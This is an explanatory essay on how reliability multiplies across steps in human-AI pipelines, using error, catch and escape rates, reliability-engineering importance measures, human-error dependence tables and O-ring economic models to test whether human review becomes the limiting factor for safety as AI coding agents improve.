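# How reliability multiplies in human-AI pipelines, and where oversight fails

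## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In a human-AI pipeline, AI systems carry out some steps of the work and people carry out the rest. Software companies, hospitals and online platforms run these pipelines, and in many of them people now do little except review what a machine has produced and either approve it or send it back. The claim to be tested is that as AI takes over more steps and performs them well, the few remaining human checks come to limit the safety of the whole pipeline. The claim is appealing partly because the success rates of steps that depend on one another multiply. Economists use the same multiplication in the O-ring model, where one poorly done task lowers the value of all the others. The terms needed to test the claim are easiest to define with a working example.

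### From a request to an approved change

Stripe's *Minions* describes how the payments company uses its own coding agents, AI programs that work through a programming task unattended. An engineer requests a change in a chat message. The agent, which Stripe calls a minion, starts on an isolated machine, gathers documentation and ticket details, and writes all of the code. Linters (small programs that flag suspect or badly formatted code) run in under five seconds, and Stripe's test system then selects relevant tests from more than three million. If a test fails and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one more attempt. After the second round of tests, the work goes back to the engineer whatever the result. The agent also writes up the change as a pull request, the standard form for proposing a change to shared code. The engineer looks it over and, if it seems right, asks a second engineer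 to review it.

Other companies can buy much the same arrangement. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that plans a change, writes it, runs and extends the tests, updates the documentation and opens the pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who asked for the change.

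A production step is one whose output the next step needs, so its failure spoils the result unless something corrects it. Writing the code is a production step, and so is writing the chat message that starts the process. An engineer writes that message, and if they ask for the wrong thing, even a flawless agent will build it. A review step inspects work already done and can stop or correct it. The second engineer performs a review step, and so do the linters and tests, without a person involved. Below, "the human step" means review by a person.

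A failed production step can ruin the result on its own, whereas a failed review step does harm only when there is an error to miss. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies this to a person and an AI who check the same work, and counts a system failure only when both overlook the same hazard.

Three rates describe what happens at a review step. The error rate, q, is the share of items that are wrong when they reach review. The catch rate, s, is the share of those wrong items that review finds and stops or corrects. The escape rate, q(1 − s), is the share of all items that are wrong and pass review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 changes reach the second engineer, that 50 are wrong, and that the engineer stops 40 of the 50. Then q is 5%, s is 80%, and the escape rate is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, so ten wrong changes enter the product. The value of q depends on the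 review step. Stripe's tests remove some errors before a person looks, so q is lower for the second engineer than for the first linter.

Companies rarely publish either number. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that the agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, all reviewed by people. That figure is not enough to work out q or s. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says of such reports in general that the volume of code going through human review does not show how deep the review was, how many defects escaped, or whether the review ever changed a decision.

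*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) separates the chance that a checker flags an error from the chance that the flagged error is then repaired. When a repair is needed, s as defined here is the product of the two. The paper also adds two rates that s leaves out: a false-alarm rate f, the chance that the checker flags a correct item, and a breakage rate b, the chance that the needless correction damages it. The share of items that are wrong after review is then q(1 − s) + (1 − q)fb. When q is very small, the second term can be larger than the first. A reviewer who damages enough correct items can leave the pipeline with more errors than it would have without review.

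### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Engineers already call review a bottleneck, usually meaning that it is slow. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes review as a constraint on how fast AI-written code ships. This is a throughput constraint, the step that limits how much work gets through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes the condition for keeping up as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. For example, a thousand changes at half an hour each need 500 hours of review, so a team with 300 hours falls behind.

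The safety constraint is the step whose improvement would most reduce the harm that gets through, and it can be a different step from the throughput constraint. Suppose an agent gets 5% of changes wrong, and a release step after review, which copies approved code to live servers, breaks a further 1%. A slow, careful reviewer who catches 99% of the bad changes lets through errors in only 0.05% of all changes. Work piles up at review, so the reviewer is the throughput constraint, but perfect review would remove only about a twentieth of the remaining failures. Fixing the release step would remove nearly all of them. Now suppose the reviewer instead skims each change in a minute and catches 20% of the bad ones. No queue forms, but errors in 4% of all changes get past review, and these account for roughly four in five failures. This reviewer is the safety constraint unless someone can improve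 the agent just as easily, and measures of delivery speed would not reveal it.

The two constraints affect each other. Naito reasons that when V × L exceeds C, either some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and the catch rate falls in both cases. Here s counts every wrong item that reaches the review step, including any that the reviewer approves unread. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes a similar mechanism in a queueing model, where congestion increases the burden of careful checking and the reviewer approves more drafts without it. A shortage of reviewers can therefore cause late work or missed errors, depending on whether the organisation waits for reviews.

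The boldest current version of the claim is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, where Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the binding constraint on economic growth is now "human verification bandwidth", the scarce capacity of people to check what machines have done. They expect it to become privately rational for firms to deploy work unverified rather than wait for a reviewer, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. On that account, the shortage of checking leads to harm and need not slow anything down. The shortage also does not show how bad the unchecked work is. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which models the same limit on checking capacity, states that its constraint does not describe the error rate of unchecked output.

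### Three claims in one

The statement that human review limits safety bundles together three propositions, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Concentration is the claim that failures cluster at the human step. If a person's approval is the last step, every bad change that reaches customers has passed a person, however good the reviewers are. To avoid this trivial reading, a test must establish whether the reviewer had a real chance to stop the failure. This depends on whether the error was visible in the material, and whether the reviewer had the time to look and the authority to refuse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. A failure under such an arrangement does occur at the human step, though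 the fault may lie with whoever designed the arrangement. The evidence would count against concentration if most serious failures began after review, never came before a reviewer, or could not have been seen by a competent one.

Degradation is the proposition that the human step gets worse as AI gets better, so that s falls as q falls. Reviewers may stop looking hard for errors they seldom find, have too little time for the volume of work, or lose skills they no longer practise. Catalini and colleagues add that if machines take over the entry-level work on which juniors learn, fewer people will become competent to check it.

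If reviewers' catch rate holds steady or rises as the AI improves, that would count against degradation. The comparison has to use errors of similar difficulty, because a better AI's remaining mistakes are subtler and an equally diligent reviewer would catch a smaller share of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes two measurements. The first is the catch rate over time on seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real work. The second compares how often reviewers override the machine with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work, but without the error rate, a low override rate could equally reflect a very good machine.

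The pipeline may become safer even if the reviewer does get worse. If the error rate q falls from 10% to 1% while the reviewer's catch rate s falls from 80% to 50%, the escape rate drops from 2% to 0.5%.

The third proposition is that the human step is the binding constraint, meaning that improving human review would improve safety most. This matters for spending, and it does not follow from the other two propositions. Because the escape rate is a product, halving the agent's errors lowers it as much as halving the reviewer's misses, so the better investment depends on which is cheaper to halve. Evidence against the proposition would be a comparison showing that the same money prevented more harm when spent on a better agent, another automated check or a faster way to reverse bad changes. If an organisation dropped the human check and harm stayed level, that alone would not settle the matter,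 since the check may have been a poor one that could have been improved.

Such comparisons are practical because the human step is increasingly a choice. GitHub announced in September (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026) that an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number of approvals a project requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files. GitHub's *Application card* for these agents still advises customers to supplement AI review with careful human review. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated ten-stage system for reviewing medical evidence, has five mandatory human decision points, but its developers leave it to a later validation study to test whether these improve or degrade overall accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding when a company can deploy an agent, requires the success rate of human review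 to be either measured or openly declared as an assumption, which is a sensible minimum for anyone who makes the third claim.

### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

The worry predates present-day AI by decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer ran the process and a human operator monitored it. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen because people do them well. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support in doing them.

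One task left to the operator is to take over when something goes wrong. This requires more skill than usual because the situation is abnormal, but the operator has been losing skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

The other task is monitoring. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Having them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it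 makes the decisions better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because if the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its work in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Most of this supports the claim about degradation. Bainbridge also hints at the binding constraint when she describes as perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If the paper bears on concentration at all, it counts against it. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though figures on this are hard to interpret because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about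 where an error began.

It is unclear how far Bainbridge's argument applies to code reviewers. Bainbridge's operator must respond to a continuous process in real time, while a pull request is a discrete item that a reviewer can read twice, run, and leave until tomorrow. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. The passages about vigilance and real-time checking therefore apply most directly when reviewers have a long queue and limited time. The passages about lost skill and about checking a superior decision-maker depend less on time pressure.

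### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from given values of q and s, and whether the three propositions must all be true or all be false, but it cannot provide the values. Naito describes the above capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Experiments can provide the values because the experimenter plants a known number of errors and can vary q while holding the task fixed. However, the sessions are short, the stakes are artificial, and participants know they are being watched.

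Field data come from real work at real volume, but in Naito's account an institution observes only the V × q × s errors its reviewers catch, and sees the V × q(1 − s) that escape only if they later cause visible trouble. A fall in recorded errors could therefore mean that the machines are making fewer errors or that reviewers are catching fewer of them. Investigations of single failures can trace how an error got past each person and program, which aggregate figures cannot do, but they start only after something has gone wrong, so they cannot supply error rates. Trials that change the review step and compare the results give the most direct evidence about the binding constraint, provided that they count the harm that gets through and include the alternative use of the money in the comparison.

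## What reliability arithmetic says about the last human step

As the AI in a pipeline improves, the value of making the human step more reliable can rise or fall, depending on what the person does. If the person carries out one production step among many AI steps, that step accounts for a growing share of the failures, and perfecting it becomes more valuable. If the person reviews finished work, a better catch rate prevents fewer failures, because there are fewer errors to catch. It is easy to apply the first result to reviewers by mistake.

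### The person as one of ten production steps

A series system works only if every part works, and a chain of production steps with no review is a series system. Out of many runs, a fraction r1 gets through the first step. Of those, a fraction r2 gets through the second, which leaves r1 × r2 of the original runs. After n steps, the fraction left is

R = r1 × r2 × ... × rn.

The rule is exact as long as each r is the success rate among runs in which every earlier step succeeded. In practice, people use success rates measured separately for each step, which assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step does not change the odds at the next. Small failure rates compound quickly over a long chain. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on AI-based software engineering, gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time but completes 20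 steps in a row only about 36% of the time.

Suppose a person writes a correct request 97% of the time, and nine AI steps then turn the request into a product. If each AI step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁹ × 0.97, or 61.1%, so it fails 38.9% of the time. If each AI step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chain fails only 3.9% of the time.

The failure rates of the ten steps do not add up to the total failure rate, because two steps can fail in the same run. Their logarithms can be added, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A step with reliability r contributes −ln r to the pipeline's total of −ln R, and its share of the risk is its contribution divided by that total. The person contributes 0.030 with either AI. The nine AI steps together contribute 0.462 with the older AI and 0.009 with the better one, so the person's share rises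 from about 6% to about 77%.

The person's step now causes about three quarters of the remaining failures, although the person has not changed and the pipeline as a whole is ten times safer. This share depends on how reliable the person is relative to the AI, so it rises when the AI improves. A company that looked only at the causes of its remaining failures might conclude that its staff had become careless. The person causes as many failures as the nine AI steps combined when each AI step is about 99.66% reliable.

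Reliability engineers use several measures, set out in Rausand's *Component Importance*, to decide where to spend money, since concentration alone does not show this. One of them, Birnbaum importance, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the change in the system's reliability per change in one part's reliability while the other parts stay the same. In a series system, it equals the product of all the other reliabilities. For the person, it therefore rises from 0.95⁹, or 0.63, with the older AI to 0.999⁹, or 0.99, with the better one. More than a third of the requests that the person got right failed later with the older AI, so extra care over requests was often wasted, whereas nearly every improvement in the requests improves the final result with the better AI.

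Birnbaum importance does not depend on the reliability of the part itself, as Rausand points out. A single step of the better AI scores 0.96, almost the same as the person, even though it has hardly any failures left to remove. Improvement potential corrects for this by multiplying the importance by the part's failure rate, which gives the gain from making that part perfect. With the better AI, the person's improvement potential rises from 1.9 percentage points to 3.0, while that of a single AI step falls from 3.2 points to 0.1.

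| Success rate of each AI step | Failure rate of the whole | Person's share of the risk | Birnbaum importance of the person's step | Gain from a perfect person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38.9% | 6% | 0.63 | 1.9 points |
| 99% | 11.4% | 25% | 0.91 | 2.7 points |
| 99.9% | 3.9% | 77% | 0.99 | 3.0 points |
| 99.99% | 3.1% | 97% | 1.00 | 3.0 points |

For production steps, the arithmetic supports the claim that the person becomes the binding constraint, but does not prove it, because nobody can make a person perfect. Rausand also defines a credible improvement potential, which is the gain from improving a part as far as is realistically possible. Training that raised the person from 97% to 97.5% would add 0.5 percentage points to the pipeline's reliability, while a new AI that raised each of its steps from 99.9% to 99.99% would add 0.8 points, even though the AI accounted for less than a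 quarter of the risk.

Few real pipelines are pure series systems. The paper on *meta-pipe*, a system for reviewing medical evidence, calculates that its ten stages, if each were 95% reliable, would all succeed only 60% of the time if errors were independent, but says this substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors at the decision points, and the stages that run fixed statistical code add no language-model errors. Many mistakes also do limited damage, since a misclassified study is just missing from the analysis.

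### Review as a barrier

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives reliability formulas for two kinds of workflow. When a workflow needs two outputs to be right, its reliability is the product of their reliabilities, ρ1 and ρ2. This is the series rule. When one right output is enough, the workflow fails only if both are wrong, so its reliability is 1 − (1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ2). Review follows the second pattern because an error escapes only if it occurs and the reviewer misses it, so the escape rate is the product q(1 − s).

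Raising the catch rate by some amount lowers the escape rate by q times that amount, where q is the share of items that are wrong, so the Birnbaum importance of the catch rate is q. If training raises a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 80%, it stops ten more errors in every 1,000 items when 10% of items are wrong, and one more when 1% are wrong. At 0.1%, it stops one more in every 10,000. The value of a better reviewer therefore shrinks towards zero as the AI improves, whereas in the series case it rose towards its maximum.

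The corresponding importance of the agent is 1 − s, the reviewer's miss rate. With q at 1% and s at 80%, taking a percentage point off the agent's error rate lowers the escape rate twenty times as much as adding a percentage point to the reviewer's catch rate. This comparison overstates the benefit of improving the agent, because one point is all of the agent's remaining error but only a twentieth of the reviewer's misses. Perfecting either would bring the escape rate to zero. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to think that review becomes the binding constraint as AI improves, and the choice of which to improve still depends on cost.

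*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports an experiment in which human checkpoints prevented fewer failures when the AI pipeline was already more reliable. The pipeline did social-science research, and it was run with and without the checkpoints, and with and without fixed code to process the data. Without the fixed code, the checkpoints cut the failure rate from 70% to 45%, preventing 25 failures per hundred runs. With it, they cut the rate from 35% to 20%, preventing 15. The checkpoints removed a broadly similar fraction of the failures in both cases, 36% and 43%.

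The paper interprets the results as a sign that checkpoints and fixed code complement each other, because removing both did more damage than the two separate removals combined. They seem instead to be substitutes, because the checkpoints prevented fewer failures when the processing was better, as q(1 − s) predicts. Neither interpretation is secure with only 20 runs in each condition, and the paper calls this part of the analysis exploratory.

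Every error that escapes was made by the agent and missed by a reviewer, so counting escaped errors alone doesn't show how good the reviewers are. To judge them, an investigator also needs to know how many errors they caught.

The catch rate can itself depend on steps in series. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks under SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the main version, an AI flags 80% of the errors of the kinds it can detect, and reviewers correct 80% of those it flags, so together they fix 64% of the detectable errors. The AI cannot flag other kinds of error, however well it performs.

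The researchers then raised each of the two rates to 100% in turn. Raising either one brought 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors when reviewers looked only at flagged cases, and 27 when reviewers also did ordinary checks on unflagged cases. Lowering the AI's rate to 60% also had nearly the same effect as lowering the reviewers' rate to 60%. The effects match in this way because the two rates are multiplied, so a low catch rate does not show whether the AI or the reviewers are at fault.

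When people review only some of an AI's work, the outcome depends heavily on whether the errors are in the part they see. In a test for *READY or Not*, AI systems answered audit questions about patients' records, and an oversight policy decided which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Two agents with nearly the same q can therefore need different amounts of human review.

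### When a better AI makes things worse

Suppose that an upgrade lowers the AI's error rate from q1 to q2, and that the catch rate falls from s1 to s2. The escape rate rises if

(1 − s2) / (1 − s1) > q1 / q2.

For more errors to get through, the miss rate must grow by a larger factor than the error rate q fell. If q falls from 10% to 1%, the miss rate has to grow more than tenfold. A reviewer who used to miss 5% of errors would have to start missing more than half of them.

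A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so a large enough improvement in the AI outweighs any decline in review. A reviewer who starts by catching 80% of errors misses 20%, and that miss rate can grow at most fivefold. If the AI's errors fell tenfold, fewer would get through than before even if this reviewer stopped checking. In general, a decline in review cannot cancel the improvement if q2 is below q1(1 − s1), that is, if the new AI makes fewer errors than used to get past the old AI and the reviewer together. A decline in review can therefore do the most damage where review used to be very good.

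Catch rates can fall because checking seems less worthwhile when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), even an AI reviewer checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate. But the catch rate can also fall when the reviewer's behaviour does not change. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, that 90 of the errors are obvious and ten are subtle, and that the reviewer catches all of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, for a catch rate of 95%. If a better AI then stops making the obvious errors, the reviewer still catches five of the ten subtle ones, but the catch rate drops to 50%.

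Five errors escape both before and after the upgrade. The reviewer's record looks much worse, but the AI's tenfold improvement did not make the pipeline safer, because it removed only errors that the reviewer was already catching. More generally, an upgrade can raise the escape rate only if the new AI makes errors that the old one did not, or if reviewers check less closely and miss errors they would have caught before.

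The escape rate can also fall while the number of escaped errors, Naito's V × q(1 − s), rises because the volume of work, V, has grown. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, so 10 errors escape. A better AI then produces 5,000 changes a month with only 1% wrong, but the reviewers can still read only 1,000, so they catch a fifth of 80%, or 16%, of all the errors. The escape rate falls from 1% to 0.84%, while the number of escaped errors rises from 10 to 42.

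Whether that is worse depends on what would have happened without the AI. If people would have made the extra 4,000 changes by hand and got more of them wrong, the AI has reduced the harm. If nobody would have made them, the team has to weigh 32 more errors against the value of the extra changes.

Expected harm also depends on the severity of errors. It is V × Σ qk(1 − sk)hk, summed over kinds of error, where hk is the average harm from one escaped error of kind k. A better AI that mostly stops making minor mistakes lowers q a lot but barely reduces the expected harm. Companies may also give a better AI more important work, which raises h. *READY or Not* accounts for severity by letting a company set a risk limit in addition to its target for average reliability. The limit can apply to conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. An agent can then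 meet the reliability target but exceed the risk limit because its rare failures cause very large losses.

### Checks that fail together

A company worried about missed errors may add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Often, though, the second reviewer is more likely than average to miss an error that the first one missed, so the pair misses more than 4%.

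Analysts of nuclear plants estimate this effect with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) defines five levels of dependence between two human tasks and gives formulas for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed. For two reviewers, let m be the second one's ordinary miss rate, here 20%.

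| Level of dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | With m = 20% | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) / 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + m) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The three middle formulas raise the miss rate by about 5%, 15% and 50% of the gap between its ordinary value and 100%. At high dependence, the second reviewer catches only 40% of the errors the first one missed, so three times as many errors get through as a company would expect if it assumed the reviewers were independent.

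Swain and Guttmann chose these percentages by judgement because they gave believable results for nuclear plants. They called them interim values and told analysts to use measured rates where they exist. Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory have since objected that the method does not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. The table is better evidence of how much the assumption of independence matters than of how any particular pair of reviewers will perform.

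The single-reviewer formula q(1 − s) holds even when the agent's and reviewer's mistakes are correlated, because s is the share of the agent's actual errors that the reviewer catches. People go wrong when they multiply two reviewers' separate miss rates or take s from a test on a different kind of error.

Swain and Guttmann considered it very unusual for a checker to be fully independent of the worker. They expected dependence to increase when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. In their example, a taxpayer who checks a sum by adding the numbers in the same order is likely to repeat any mistake. Adding the column in the opposite direction reduces the dependence, though the taxpayer may still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. Waiting a day makes the second calculation nearly independent of the first. These methods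 help little with an ambiguous instruction on the form, which the taxpayer will probably misread the same way every time. Similarly, a second engineer who reads the same ambiguous request as the first may repeat the first engineer's misreading.

Many dependent failures have a common cause. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who calibrates three devices with the same test equipment. If the technician had a separate 1% chance of getting each one wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician also has a 1% chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which would affect all three. They assume that when a second device also seemed to need adjusting, the technician would become suspicious and recheck the equipment nine times out of ten. That leaves a one in a thousand chance that all three end up wrong, a thousand times the independent estimate.

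AI systems also have common causes of failure. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents, warns that components often share models, data, infrastructure or policy, so a backup can fail along with the system it backs up. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reports spreadsheet tests in which a small model trained for checking helped to rescue six of 400 tasks that would otherwise have failed. When the model that had produced the spreadsheets also checked them, the number fell to two. These runs were preliminary, the numbers are tiny and the company was testing its own product, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if a checker's errors depend on the producer's.

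A person and an AI can also fail together. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* calculates that if a person misses 20% of laboratory hazards and an AI misses 30%, the two together miss 6%. The calculation assumes that their misses are independent, and the paper acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is people deferring uncritically to wrong AI output. If the AI looks first and the person's misses depend heavily on the AI's, THERP's formula for high dependence gives the person a 60% chance of missing a hazard that the AI missed. Together they then miss 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, which is hardly better than the 20% the person would miss alone.

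Dependence has the opposite effect in a series system, which fails if any one task fails. Swain and Guttmann give an example of three tasks with failure rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. As dependence rises from low to high, the chance that at least one task fails drops from about 6% to 5.5%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. The chance that all three fail rises from about 0.015% to about 1.3%. Shared weaknesses therefore do great harm in a set of checks, which fails only when every check fails, but little harm in a chain of production steps.

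*From Determinism to Delegation* argues that the series rule gives an upper bound on the reliability of real agents because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Correlation alone would make the rule a lower bound. It is an upper bound only if steps perform worse in a chain than in separate tests, for example because a flaw too small to count as a failure makes the next step harder.

### Errors carried from step to step

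*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors through agent runs. It distinguishes contamination, where an agent keeps a wrong intermediate result and reuses it, from cascade, where one error influences several later events. In an example from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a misread value at step two leads to a wrong filter at step three and a wrong answer at step six. The later errors do not affect R in a strict series system, since the run had already failed at step two. But a reviewer may find the original mistake harder to catch, because the later steps agree with it and the work may look consistent.

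When reliability multiplies across steps, one final check can prevent slightly more failures than a check after every step. A pipeline of ten steps, each 95% reliable, fails 40% of the time without review. A final check that catches 80% of the bad results reduces failures to 8%, assuming someone then fully corrects them. A check after every step that fixes 80% of that step's errors leaves a failure rate of 9.6% and requires ten times as many checks. Checking each step is worthwhile if the early checks catch a larger share of errors than the final one would, or if late repairs take much more work.

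Checking after every step helps little if the checks miss most errors. In the spreadsheet tests, the automated checker flagged about 20% of the wrong results and the repair worked about 75% of the time, so s was only about 15%. Adding a check of that quality after each of the ten steps would raise the success rate from 60% to 65%.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

These calculations assume that harm results from a part failing. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who works on the safety of complex systems, rejects that premise. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that accidents can also happen when every part works as intended but the parts interact in an unsafe way. According to MIT lecture slides, making every component highly reliable would do nothing to prevent such accidents. Leveson's slides for a USENIX conference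 use the example of battery fires on the Boeing 787. The aircraft's software met all of its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. Various electronics shut down, including the ventilation, which left no way to direct smoke out of the cabin.

The same could happen with AI-written code. Suppose that one change makes a shop's website retry any payment that fails, and another makes the payment system report slow payments as failed. Each change does what was requested, passes its tests and deserves approval when a reviewer reads it separately. Together they charge customers twice if their payments are slow. Neither change is wrong on its own, so there is no error to count in q or for the reviewer to catch.

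Counting any change that contributes to harm as an error would keep the formula true, but q and s would no longer describe one change and its reviewer. Whether the second change is an error would depend on the first, and testing reviewers on single changes would not measure how well they notice the combination.

The objection only partly undermines the arithmetic. According to the MIT slides, reliability engineering can improve safety in relatively simple electromechanical systems, where most accidents start with a failed component. Systems with a lot of software or human involvement need a different approach, according to the slides, and AI pipelines have both. How much this matters depends on the share of serious harm that comes from interactions between components that each work correctly. If that share is large, more careful review of single changes cannot be the binding constraint, whatever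 the values of q and s.

Dulac and colleagues also doubt the usual remedy of adding more checks. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and they agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

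They prefer to remove hazards or to loosen the links between parts. In their account, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided it into sectors with limited contact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes in time. A software company could apply the same idea by releasing each change to a few customers first, which would limit the damage from the double charges even though no reviewer had foreseen them.

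## O-ring models of production and automation

Economists who apply O-ring models to AI predict that when machines take over some of a person's tasks, the person has more time for the rest and does them better. These models describe output, costs and wages, so their prediction applies to the safety of a pipeline only if people spend the freed time on checking and catch more errors as a result.

### Kremer's production function

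The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because the launch temperature made one kind of seal, the O-rings, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) named a model of production after those seals. Kremer wanted to explain, among other things, how small differences in skill could produce huge differences in income between countries.

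In the model, a product requires n tasks. Each worker has a quality Q, which is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after that worker has done the task. (Kremer's own symbol is q, which here stands for the error rate.) Workers make mistakes independently, and expected output is

y = k^α × (Q1 × Q2 × ... × Qn) × n × B,

where k is the amount of capital, α governs how much capital adds, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone works perfectly.

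Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one worker adds more output when the other workers are good. Economists call such inputs complements. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and there are two workers with quality 0.9 and two with quality 0.5. Pairing like with like gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25, or 1.06, while two mixed pairs give 0.90. Firms with good workers therefore bid the most for other good workers, which is Kremer's explanation of why secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks. Bottlenecks also multiply, so if quality halves in two tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for skill in every other task.

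In 2015 the economist David Autor applied this reasoning to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human links become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage. When a person performs one of many production steps, the Birnbaum importance of that step rises for the same reason.

Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. The assumption is plausible for production but often wrong for review, where two mediocre reviewers can catch as many errors as one excellent reviewer if their misses are independent.

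Kremer's basic model has no review steps. A variant comes closer to including them, because tasks happen in sequence and workers stop working on defective items. In Kremer's example, Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if an assistant had painted the rest of the figure acceptably. Late mistakes destroy more valuable work, so the best workers end up at the later stages. But every mistake in this variant is noticed immediately, so no defective item reaches a buyer and the only loss is the work already done.

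### More time for fewer tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to the model. One worker performs all the tasks in a job and divides a fixed number of hours among them. The firm can give any task to a machine that does it at a given quality, and the worker then spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks. In Alex Imas's version, from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the quality of a manual task is the worker's productivity multiplied by the hours spent on it.

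Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten similar tasks and spends an hour on each. If machines take over eight of them, the worker can spend five hours on each of the other two, and the quality of both rises fivefold. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, output rises 25-fold if the machines do the other eight as well as the worker did. Output still rises if the machines' quality is above about 67% of the worker's earlier quality, since 0.67⁸ is about 1/25. This gain from concentrating on fewer tasks is called the focus effect.

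In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm cannot decide task by task what to automate, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Firms may therefore adopt several machines at once, even if the machines improve gradually. Workers' income can rise when a job is partly automated, because automation increases the value of the bottleneck tasks that remain. Indices that simply add up the tasks AI could do will therefore overstate job losses when tasks are complements.

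The model's most important prediction for safety is that people will do the remaining steps better. Bainbridge expected them to do worse, and the disagreement is about how much an extra hour helps. In Imas's version, the worker's productivity per hour is constant, so five hours on a task achieve five times as much as one. That may be roughly true of preparing a negotiation, but it is unlikely to be true of watching for rare faults, given Bainbridge's evidence on how soon attention fades. The model also leaves out any loss of skill through lack of practice.

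The focus effect is smaller if quality means a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the worker used to get each of the ten tasks right 90% of the time. Extra hours can raise the success rate on the two tasks the worker still does to 100% at most. To keep the whole job's success rate from falling, the machines must get each of their tasks right at least 88% of the time. Without the cap, a quality of about 60% would be enough.

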